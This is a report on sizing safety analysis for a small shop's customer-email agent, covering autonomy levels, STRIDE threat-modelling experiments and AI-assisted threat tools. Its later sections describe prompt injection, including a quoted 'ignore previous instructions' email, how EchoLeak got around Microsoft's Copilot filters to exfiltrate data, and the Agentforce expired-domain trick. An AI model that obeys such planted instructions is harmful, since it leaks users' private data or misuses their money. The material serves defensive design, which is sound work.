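# How much safety analysis is enough before deploying a modest AI agent

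## What a modest agent is and what safety analysis means

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search a database, send an email or move money, so its mistakes can have effects without a person acting on them. Safety analysis means finding out how such a system could cause harm, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and what would prevent it. Large companies have departments for this, but a small business that wants an agent to handle its inbox has a few people and perhaps a few days, so it has to decide when it has done enough analysis to start using the agent.

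The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic's requires that the language model direct its own process and tool use. A fixed script that sorts email with a model's help might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. Anthropic's narrower definition is the useful one for safety analysis, because nobody can list the steps in advance when the model chooses them.

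### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

The shop agent, an invented example, shows the loop on a small scale. It answers customer email for an online shop with five staff. It reads about 2,000 emails a month, looks up orders, sends replies and issues refunds of up to 50 euros without approval. Larger refunds go to staff, and the payment service rejects any that the agent attempts.

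Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The agent software sends the email to the language model together with the shop's standing instructions. The model replies with a request to look up the order. Ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the record, which shows that the mug cost 18 euros and arrived on Tuesday. The model then requests a refund, the payment service issues it, and the model drafts a reply for the mail system to send. The model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, so the model never accesses the bank account directly.

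Five parts of the agent matter here. The model is a language model that the shop rents from an AI company and cannot inspect. The instructions are text that the shop writes, such as its returns policy. The memory is what the agent keeps from earlier exchanges, in this case the previous messages in the customer's thread. The tools are the functions that the model may call to read mail, look up an order, send mail or issue a refund. The credentials are the passwords and keys that the tools use to log in to the mailbox, the order database and the payment account.

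The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead divides the system into eight components, including logging and a group of controls that covers access rights and human approvals. A good model does not make up for a careless set-up. As Anthropic points out, attackers can exploit a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. A small team cannot change the model, but it largely chooses the other four parts in the earlier list.

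### Privileges and autonomy

Privileges are what the agent's credentials let it read, change, spend or send, whatever its instructions say. The payment service enforces the shop agent's 50-euro limit, so the agent's privilege ends at 50 euros per refund. If the limit were only written in the instructions, the privilege would extend to everything the payment account allows, and a model that made an error or was manipulated could use it.

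Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without a person approving each step. It varies separately from privileges, which IMDA calls "action-space". IMDA illustrates this with four versions of a software engineering agent. With few privileges and little autonomy, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them. With few privileges and more autonomy, it can search and read every file to diagnose a fault, but it cannot change anything or reach outside systems. With wide privileges and little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. With wide privileges and high autonomy, it browses the web and writes, tests and deploys code on its own.

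The distinction matters because the two properties affect different parts of a risk estimate. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. It counts the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions toward impact, and autonomy toward likelihood, reasoning that a more autonomous agent is less predictable. It counts access to external systems toward both, because such access lets an agent do more damage there and exposes it to more untrusted material. Cutting the shop agent's refund limit from 50 euros to 20 would therefore reduce the damage from a bad refund without making bad refunds rarer. Requiring the agent to follow a returns procedure step by step would mainly reduce how often bad refunds happen.

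### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by the role left to the user. They hold the model, tools and environment constant and run one user's request through all five levels. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the research request |
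|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research and calls on the agent for search terms, summaries or code suggestions. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
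| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, an access key or a yes to the report format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Only the user's role changes from row to row, so autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from a more capable model. A weak agent can also run at a high level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can call only a calculator but processes large numbers of sums in the background with nobody watching.

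The shop agent is at level 5 for replies and small refunds. For larger refunds it is at level 4, because it stops and a member of staff decides. The scale does not fit perfectly, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In a shop that is the customer, but the staff are the people who would approve or observe. A customer who asks for a refund is not an independent check on whether the refund is right, so the level has to describe the staff's role.

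High autonomy is common in products of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 13 of which are platforms on which businesses build their own. Agents built on these platforms often run at autonomy levels 3 to 5 once deployed, and events such as a new email can trigger them with no person involved in the task. Adding an approval step does not always reduce an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues warn of users who disengage and approve whatever appears, and an agent with such an approver is nominally at level 4 but operates close to level 5.

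### What makes an agent modest

"Modest agent" is this report's working label, not an official category, for an agent that runs on an existing model, has few tools and a narrow task, and can do only limited harm at worst. The shop agent is meant as a plain example and resembles products already on sale. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business added three new capabilities to its customer service agents on 30 November 2026.

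The shop agent would not count as modest on published scales, however. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents on five steps by what they can affect, from reasoning over supplied text up to actions that are hard to undo. Payments are on the top step. Agents that combine the top step with high autonomy fall in the corner of the paper's diagram with the highest barrier to practical deployment. The paper's example is an agent that carries out a whole procurement process. The case for calling the shop agent modest rests on the size of its refunds, but the scale sorts actions by kind, regardless of amount, so the agent falls in the same corner.

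The 50-euro limit applies to each refund, not to the total. If the agent refunded the maximum for each of 2,000 emails in a month, the shop would lose 100,000 euros, which could bankrupt a business with five staff. The worst case is limited only if somebody notices the refunds piling up or a second limit caps the daily total.

Mistakes with money are also easier to put right than leaks of personal information. An action is reversible if the harm it does can be undone, not just the record of it. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a manager's approval does not make an irreversible step reversible. After a mistaken refund, the shop can correct its books and may get the money back, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent sends a home address to the wrong person.

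Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how unusual this is. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The paper's example is an email to a customer, which the shop agent sends routinely. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an earlier version of a file is usually easy to restore, so the 0.8% figure is a poor guide to customer service. The data also come from a single provider, whose own model classified each call separately.

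### The basic terms of safety analysis

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what is done about it. For agents, IMDA recommends adding taint tracing, or following untrusted data through the system to see where it can end up. In the shop, that path is short and worrying, because anyone can write to the mailbox and their text goes straight to the model that requests refunds.

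This invites prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent treats the text as instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing instructions to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The company trains its models to recognise such text and monitors traffic for attacks, but says these defences are not guaranteed to work.

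Screening is a quick first check to decide whether fuller analysis is needed. The result is often a risk tier, which sets how much scrutiny a system or an action gets. Tiers can also come from a longer assessment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for firms that build their own agents, scores each agent on twelve dimensions, with separate scores for autonomy and for authority to act. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, puts agents with little agency through a lightweight process and those at the middle levels through an impact assessment, and escalates those at the highest level to an architecture review.

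A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Feng and colleagues, it includes objectives, an argument that the system meets them, the supporting evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The shop's safety case might cover refunds and order questions in two languages, and it would no longer apply if the agent began to answer questions about product safety.

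Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. IMDA says some risk will always remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable.

A small team can rely on its supplier for little of the safety analysis. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products and found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results for them. Providers of the platforms on which businesses build agents tended to leave the safeguards to the customer.

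### Three senses of "enough"

How much analysis is enough before a small team starts running an agent with known privileges and a known level of autonomy, and what should prompt the team to analyze the agent again? The answer depends on what "enough" means, and the word has legal, economic and assurance senses.

Legally, a team has done enough analysis when it has met its duties. Some duties apply however safe testing shows the agent to be. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect California customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back. Other legal standards depend on the risk, such as proportionality (the burden of a safeguard should fit the risk it addresses) and the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

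In economics, analysis is enough when the next hour costs more than it saves. Suppose an hour of staff time costs the shop 40 euros, and the next hour of review has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cost 2,000 euros. That hour is worth spending because it saves 100 euros on average. Once the obvious faults are fixed and the chance falls below 2%, another hour costs more than it saves. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole projects, and advises organisations to write down an agent's expected value before they commit to it, so that they can weigh the benefit against the overhead of governing it. The 5% is the weak point of the calculation, because a team that has never reviewed an agent has little basis for estimating it. If the team finds nothing for several hours, the agent may be sound, or the team may be looking in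 the wrong place.

In assurance, the discipline of justifying confidence in a system, analysis is enough when the evidence shows that the residual risk is acceptable. That judgment can become outdated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority must stay justified by current evidence, operating conditions and risk tolerance, and that it can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed. For example, a new style of fraudulent email would be reason enough for the shop to review its analysis.

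The three senses can conflict for the same agent. For example, a crafted email might make the shop agent reveal another customer's address. Most of the harm would fall on the customer, so the shop might expect to lose very little and conclude that further analysis isn't worthwhile. Someone judging the residual risk on the customer's behalf could reasonably refuse to accept it. A court or a data protection authority might side with either, depending on what precautions the law requires of a business that size. Instead of analysing the risk further, the shop could limit the order lookup to orders placed from the sender's own email address and exclude street addresses, which would leave much less to analyse.

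## Experiments on what threat analysis finds and misses

Researchers have measured what teams find per hour of threat modelling by giving them a system to analyse, recording their hours and comparing the threats they list with those that experts consider applicable. Most of these experiments use STRIDE, which checks each part of a system against six kinds of attack. Microsoft developed the method for ordinary software.

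### How STRIDE works

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) divides the method into four steps. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters a system, where it goes and where it is stored. The diagram contains external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows between them. The analyst also records assumptions, such as whether connections use encryption, because these determine which threats can apply.

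A small diagram of the shop agent would have 13 elements. The customer, the staff, the payment service and the supplier's language model are external entities. The agent software is the only process. The order database and the stored email threads are data stores. Six data flows connect the agent software to everything else, counting each two-way exchange as one.

In the second step, the analyst looks up which kinds of attack apply to each element.

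| Kind of attack | Applies to | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as another user or program | External entities, processes | A fraudster writes from an address that imitates a customer's. |
| Tampering: changing data or software without permission | Processes, data stores, data flows | An intruder alters a delivery date so that a late return qualifies for a refund. |
| Repudiation: denying an action afterwards | External entities, processes | A customer denies having asked for a refund. |
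| Information disclosure: obtaining private data | Processes, data stores, data flows | A reply contains another customer's address. |
| Denial of service: making something unavailable to its users | Processes, data stores, data flows | A flood of emails stops the agent from answering customers. |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining access that the system normally protects | Processes | An email persuades the agent to issue a refund that the returns policy forbids. |

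The 13 elements give 38 combinations to examine: 8 for the external entities, 6 for the process, 6 for the data stores and 18 for the data flows.

In the third step, the analyst looks for concrete threats to each combination, using tree-shaped checklists whose branches end in specific threats, and discards those that the assumptions rule out. For example, an attack on a connection's encryption is irrelevant if the connection is unencrypted. In the fourth step, the analyst documents the remaining threats in any format. Scandariato and colleagues used misuse cases, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where the system could prevent or detect the attack.

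The reference book with these trees came out in 2006, long before anyone built agents on language models, so an analyst has to think of prompt injection without a checklist. It fits most naturally under elevation of privilege, because the sender of a crafted email gets the agent to use access that the sender lacks. But the diagram can hide it, because the shop's model counts as an external entity, and the table lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities. The analyst would have to think of prompt injection while looking at the agent software.

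### The Leuven study

To measure how much effort STRIDE takes and what it finds, Scandariato and colleagues had final-year master's students in computer science at KU Leuven in Belgium apply it to a digital publishing system for newspapers. The core study ran over two years with 41 students in ten teams. They attended three lectures of two and a half hours each, started work in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish. The system's documentation was about 50 pages long, and most teams analysed only part of the system, such as the functions for readers and advertisers. The students had to assume that the system had no login, no logging and no encryption, so there were many threats to find.

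Two of the researchers decided which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied. They then independently graded the 260 threats the teams reported and disagreed on fewer than 4%.

The average team spent 25.1 person-hours on the task, about half of them on documentation. It reported 21.1 valid threats and 4.9 invalid ones, and overlooked 38.7. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were valid (precision), but it found only 36% of the applicable threats (recall). Excluding documentation time, teams found 1.8 valid threats an hour.

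The typical team did worse than these averages. One team found 53 valid threats and overlooked two. It had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, and reported the most invalid threats. Without that team, average recall falls to 0.29.

Teams that spent longer did not find more valid threats, so the hours a team spends are weak evidence of how thorough it was. This doesn't show that extra hours are useless. There were only ten teams, they reported their own hours, and some may have taken longer because they were struggling. The result also compares different teams, whereas a small business wants to know what the same team would gain by continuing.

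The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the first two steps of STRIDE as easy and the last two as normal in difficulty, and conversations at their final exams confirmed the researchers' impression. This evidence is weaker than the counts because nobody asked the students directly how complete they thought their analysis was. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes planned experiments in which participants would estimate their own precision and recall.

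Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (rank correlation 0.81). Scandariato and colleagues suggest that being aware of the difficulty may improve results. Teams may also have learned how hard the task was only by doing more of it. Either way, finding the analysis easy is not evidence that a team has finished.

In a third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access controls to the system before analysing it. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, compared with 14 before, and the work took 73.75 hours, nearly three times as long. Recall was 0.31 and precision 0.76. The larger system may have cancelled out any benefit of the extra time, and only one researcher graded the reports, but recall was evidently low even when the system had some security.

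The recall of 0.36 was measured against a catalogue of threats. The researchers counted a threat as overlooked if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system and did not appear in the team's report, whether it was serious or trivial. The teams overlooked more denial-of-service threats than any other kind, and nearly three times as many as they found. In the shop, many of these would matter little, because staff could answer the mail themselves for a day. A team could therefore have low recall and still have found the threats that matter. Recall also doesn't count serious threats missing from the catalogue, which for an agent would include prompt injection, so a team could miss one and still score well.

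An incomplete analysis can still improve a system. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four assumed users would log in somehow, although the assignment explicitly covered login. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. The study had only four teams and no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same system twice.

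### A replication with less time

Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, give an idea of what happens when teams have little time. They repeated an experiment, separate from the Leuven study, that compared going through the diagram element by element with going through it interaction by interaction (for instance, a device sending a command to a server). Their 45 students, nearly all in pairs, had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system.

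The element-by-element teams found 5.3 valid threats on average with a precision of 0.40, and the interaction-by-interaction teams found 5.9 with a precision of 0.43. More than half of the threats a typical team reported were therefore invalid. In the original experiment, larger teams with about four hours found 14.3 and 11.6 valid threats, respectively, with precision of 0.62 and 0.58. Mbaka and Tuma attribute the lower counts to the smaller teams, but the shorter time could also have contributed. Some errors were in how threats were written up, since the graders rejected threats without a description. One team alone had 63 invalid entries.

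Among individual teams, time again had little connection to results. The fastest of the 22 teams took 55 minutes and found ten valid threats, while the slowest took five and a half hours and found three. The correlation is about −0.1 across all the teams and about 0.3 without those two, but with so few teams neither value is distinguishable from zero. The times come from an online survey tool, so they may include breaks.

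Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, so their experiment cannot confirm or correct the Leuven figure. But in both studies, students found few valid threats of repudiation or elevation of privilege. This is a concern when analysing an agent if prompt injection belongs under elevation of privilege.

### Ranking the assets first

If a team is going to miss some threats, it is better to miss the unimportant ones. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, tested eSTRIDE, a version of STRIDE designed to focus analysis on the important threats. In ordinary STRIDE, analysts go through the diagram element by element and rank the threats at the end. In eSTRIDE, they first list the assets, such as data or software that needs protection, and rate how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matter. They then trace only the assets with at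 least one high rating, from origin to destination, and leave out kinds of attack that don't affect the highly rated properties.

The researchers compared the methods at two companies, with two teams at each. One company makes trucks and buses. Its participants, most of whom had security training, analysed a phone app that updates a truck's software. The other develops autonomous driving technology. Its participants, who were security novices, analysed a test rig for driving components. The researchers judged which threats were valid and how serious they were, and checked doubtful cases with the companies.

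| Company and method | Time | Valid threats | High-priority threats | High-priority threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker, STRIDE | 3 h 50 min | 12 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Truck maker, eSTRIDE | 5 h 10 min | 13 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Autonomous driving company, STRIDE | 7 h | 40 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Autonomous driving company, eSTRIDE | 5 h 45 min | 32 | 15 | 2.6 |

The teams at each company found similar numbers of valid threats per hour, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority ones. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found all four high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, plus four more. At the autonomous driving company, the two teams together found 17 different high-priority threats, including four that both found. The STRIDE team missed 11 and the eSTRIDE team missed two.

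In exchange, the eSTRIDE teams missed some less serious threats. The team at the autonomous driving company missed 18 medium-priority and 6 low-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, and the team at the truck maker missed 2 and 4. These are minimums, because they exclude threats that both teams missed.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many threats both teams missed. At the autonomous driving company, the eSTRIDE team found 14 of the 40 threats (35%) on the STRIDE team's list. If it also found 35% of all the threats in the system, its 32 threats imply a total of about 91. The two teams together found 58, which would leave about 33 that both missed. This estimate is probably too high, because the methods direct teams to different places and so reduce the overlap. Still, two people who analyse a system separately can compare their lists to get some idea of how complete they are,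 which they couldn't get from either list alone.

At the truck maker, the STRIDE team finished early although it had missed at least four high-priority threats. This fits the impression from Leuven that teams don't notice what they have missed.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the people. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that teamwork may affect a team's performance, and that some of the researchers had invented the method they were testing. They also didn't test eSTRIDE's assumption that serious threats cluster around highly rated assets, though they saw nothing that contradicted it. They noticed that many serious threats lay at the system's boundary with the outside world, and suggest working from the outside in, which in the shop means starting with incoming email.

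The results are encouraging for teams without a security specialist. The novices' precision was 0.8 with STRIDE and 0.7 with eSTRIDE, and they found about six valid threats an hour, roughly twice the rate of the trained teams. They spent less time debating whether an attack was feasible, which sometimes stalled the trained teams. Most of the novices' errors were duplicates. Tuma and colleagues suggest that a small organisation could let its own staff do the analysis and hire an expert only to check it. The expert could remove duplicates quickly, but would have to repeat some of the analysis to find missed threats.

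### Trials with AI applications and AI analysts

None of the systems in these experiments was an AI agent. The systems in trials from 2026 are more like AI agents, but in those trials software, rather than a team of people, generates the lists of threats.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of deciding which threats count by using two deliberately insecure applications with 70 known flaws between them. Microsoft's STRIDE tool, which derives threats from a diagram and a fixed library, covered 39 of the flaws but none of the ten in a mock bank's AI customer support, the part most like the shop agent. ThreMoLIA, which Adamov and colleagues built, gives a language model the diagram and several threat catalogues, including some written for AI. It covered 65 flaws, including all ten in the customer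 support.

The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in several ways. ThreMoLIA's result for the bank combines runs with different amounts of documentation. With only the diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws instead of 58, still more than the 35 that Microsoft's tool covered. The scoring also counted only hits, so a tool could add any number of irrelevant threats without penalty, and Adamov and colleagues did not measure how long an analyst would need to sort through them. The complete miss on AI customer support is still informative, because a library without such threats would be expected to miss them.

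In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to perform STRIDE analysis, on agents that shop and pay for people. Using a method designed for AI agents, they first catalogued 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's rules for such payments. They then ran STRIDE-GPT once for each of five ways of setting up the protocol. It found 19 of the threats fully and 13 in part, and missed 16. Two outside annotators with cybersecurity experience reviewed the missed threats and judged all 16 to be genuine and distinct.

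STRIDE-GPT missed only one of the nine threats in which an attacker fakes or misuses someone's authority. It missed four of the ten in which the attacker manipulates what the agent reads or does, so that a payment is correctly signed but isn't what the user wanted. Prompt injection against the shop agent is similar, because the payment service would receive a valid refund request. As in the Leuven study, Aviv and colleagues counted misses against a catalogue they had compiled themselves. They rated only eight of its 48 threats as high risk.

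We can't conclude from the 32 out of 48 and the students' recall of 0.36 that AI now does this better than people, because the systems and catalogues differ too much. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) made a direct comparison between 56 threat models from six AI tools and the work of human novices and experts, on two systems that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on threats that call for expertise. How the tools prompted the model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. Newer models may well do better, but a small team using a general chatbot would also have to write good prompts.

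AI tools can shift the bottleneck from listing threats to judging them. The five runs of STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat descriptions, and someone has to decide which are real and which are important. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, a 2024 registered report, describes a pilot with 41 students and a plan to test whether diagrams and language models help professionals judge threats. Until such trials have results, an AI-generated list is best used as a second list to compare with the team's own.

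### Can a shorter analysis find more?

A shorter analysis beat a longer one only at the autonomous driving company. The eSTRIDE team there found 15 high-priority threats, while the STRIDE team found six and spent 75 minutes more. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team took 80 minutes longer than the STRIDE team and had four members instead of three. These two teams found high-priority threats at similar rates, 0.39 per person-hour for eSTRIDE and 0.35 for STRIDE.

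Ranking assets also delays the search for threats. At the truck maker, drawing the diagram and rating the assets took half of the eSTRIDE team's time. By the end of the first day, that team had found one high-priority threat, while the STRIDE team had found most of the four it would eventually find, so stopping then would have favored the team without a ranking. The case for a short, ranked analysis therefore depends on the team having time to finish analyzing its most important assets. This should be easier for the shop than for the truck maker, whose diagrams had about 42 elements.

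The ranking can also be wrong. The researchers agreed with 73% of the STRIDE teams' threat ratings at the truck maker but only 32% at the autonomous driving company, where they lowered half of the ratings. Rating a threat too high wastes some time, but rating an asset too low is worse because eSTRIDE then removes it from the analysis.

Suppose the shop's staff rate the refund account high for integrity and customers' addresses medium for confidentiality, as they might well do, because a leaked address would do the shop itself little harm. Following eSTRIDE, they would trace how a crafted email could lead to a bad refund but leave out information disclosure, so they would not check whether a reply could contain someone else's address. If they rated both assets high, they would follow two paths, one from the incoming email to the payment service and the other from the order database to the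 outgoing reply. The evidence from these two companies suggests that a few hours on those paths would be more useful than the same hours on all 38 combinations. A still shorter check, such as a three-question screen for data theft, would cover only the second path.

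## A three-question screen for data theft and the EchoLeak flaw

A short threat analysis in common use consists of three yes-or-no questions. Does the agent have access to private data? Can text from strangers reach it? Can it send information out? In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that if all three answers are yes, an attacker can easily trick the agent into handing over the data. The three questions cover one use of prompt injection, data theft.

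The danger exists because a language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of a file as a single sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

### Why removing one condition is enough

Data theft through an agent takes three steps. The attacker's instructions have to reach the agent, the agent has to fetch something worth stealing, and the data has to get out. Removing any one step prevents the theft, so nobody has to predict how an attacker will word a malicious email. An agent that reads only its owner's files never receives the instructions, one without access to private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that can't send anything out can't deliver data to the attacker even if it follows the instructions.

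A filter that looks for suspicious text only makes a step in an attack less likely to succeed. Willison calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 50 differently worded emails would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also learn from their failures. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of blog posts, describes a study in which attackers who adapted their attempts got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

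An agent often needs private data and outside text to do its job, so suppliers usually block the route by which stolen data would leave. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomes one example, a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests. The setting is meant to stop only the last step of the theft, sending the data out, and OpenAI acknowledges that planted instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers.

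### How EchoLeak worked

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could use Microsoft 365 Copilot to steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions and summarises documents inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It did not look like a way to send data anywhere, since it could not send an email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public reports.

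Copilot had access to plenty of private data: the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to the researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot could open only what its user could open, but this limit did not protect the data, because the attacker's instructions took effect with the user's access.

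The untrusted content came through the same mailbox. When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal files and follow the email's instructions.

Of the three conditions, the way to send data out was the least obvious. Copilot could produce an answer that made the program displaying it request something from an outside server, and that request carried the stolen data. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, but in Reddy and Gujral's account the employee did have to ask Copilot a question.

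Microsoft already knew about the danger. It had a detector for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which content could load, but the researchers got around each of them. Microsoft would therefore have learned little from the three questions about where the danger lay, though it would have seen that Copilot met all three conditions even with the filters. A customer's team might have learned more if it read the third question broadly. If the team had asked only whether Copilot could send email, it would have answered no and approved the product.

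Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, trying a fix in April and finding further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered this very long for a flaw of this kind, and said that part of the delay came from finding the right Microsoft teams and explaining the problem to them. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that the flaw had not affected any of them. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical in its database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), with a score of 9.3 out of 10.

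According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes include stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's material in some contexts. The first change is another filter, while the second removes a condition for data theft but makes Copilot somewhat less useful. Reddy and Gujral did not test either change. Customers could not have repaired the flaw themselves, but they could have limited the damage by giving each employee, and therefore Copilot, access to fewer files.

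In Aim's own report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) suggested that other assistants and agents might have the same kind of flaw. Willison's posts describe several examples. In September 2025, researchers extracted sales contacts from Salesforce's Agentforce by planting instructions in a public web form. Salesforce restricted where its pages could load images from, but one approved web address had expired, and the researchers registered it. In May 2026, a flaw came to light in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. Its agents could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could leak files.

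These were demonstrations by researchers, so we can learn little from them about how often criminals try the same thing. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, describes the threat as "still mostly theory". It also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. A small shop therefore has little evidence of how likely it is to face such an attack, though there is good evidence that the attack works.

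### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. The security company Blue41 objects in *Beyond the lethal trifecta* that agents now also make payments, delete files and run up bills. If a crafted email gets the shop agent to issue an undeserved refund, the shop loses money even though no data leaves it, and Willison's three questions would not reveal the problem.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the questions to cover such cases. An agent may have at most two of three properties within a session:

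- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record or an account balance. A session ends when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously, and at a minimum needs human approval or another reliable check.

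Meta's main example, Email-Bot, resembles the shop agent. It reads a person's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Meta offers three ways to prevent this. Email-Bot could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The shop can't use the first option because its customers are strangers, or the second because the agent needs order data to deal with a broken mug, so it has to restrict what the agent sends and does.

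Willison praised the rule for covering more than data theft, but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule consistent, but it requires a team to decide which systems matter, which takes more thought than a simple yes-or-no question.

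### The shop agent fails

The shop agent reads customers' orders, takes email from anyone and sends replies, so it meets all three of Willison's conditions. Stealing data from it would be simpler than stealing from Copilot, because the agent's job is to reply to strangers. An attacker could ask about someone else's order and receive that customer's address in an ordinary reply. The agent fails Meta's rule for the same reason, and it meets that rule's third condition in two ways, by sending replies and by issuing refunds.

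An agent that can't refund more than 50 euros at a time therefore gets the same result as an assistant with access to a large company's files. Neither screen measures how much data is at risk or how sensitive it is. If its agent fails, the shop should change the design or analyse further, and three fairly easy changes are available.

| Change | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
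| Replies go only to the email address on the order | A stranger quotes another customer's order number and receives the details. | Buy something, then ask for other customers' details. |
| The agent can read only that one order | Other customers' details end up in a reply. | Pose as a customer and get the shop to send that customer a misleading message. |
| Refunds go only to the original payment method | A refund goes to an account of the attacker's choosing. | Buy something, keep it and get the money back. |

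The changes work only if ordinary software enforces them. The mail system has to take the recipient's address from the order record, whatever the model writes. Before the model runs, another program has to match the email to an order and give the model only that order's record and that customer's earlier messages. Each email should start a new session so nothing carries over from one customer to the next.

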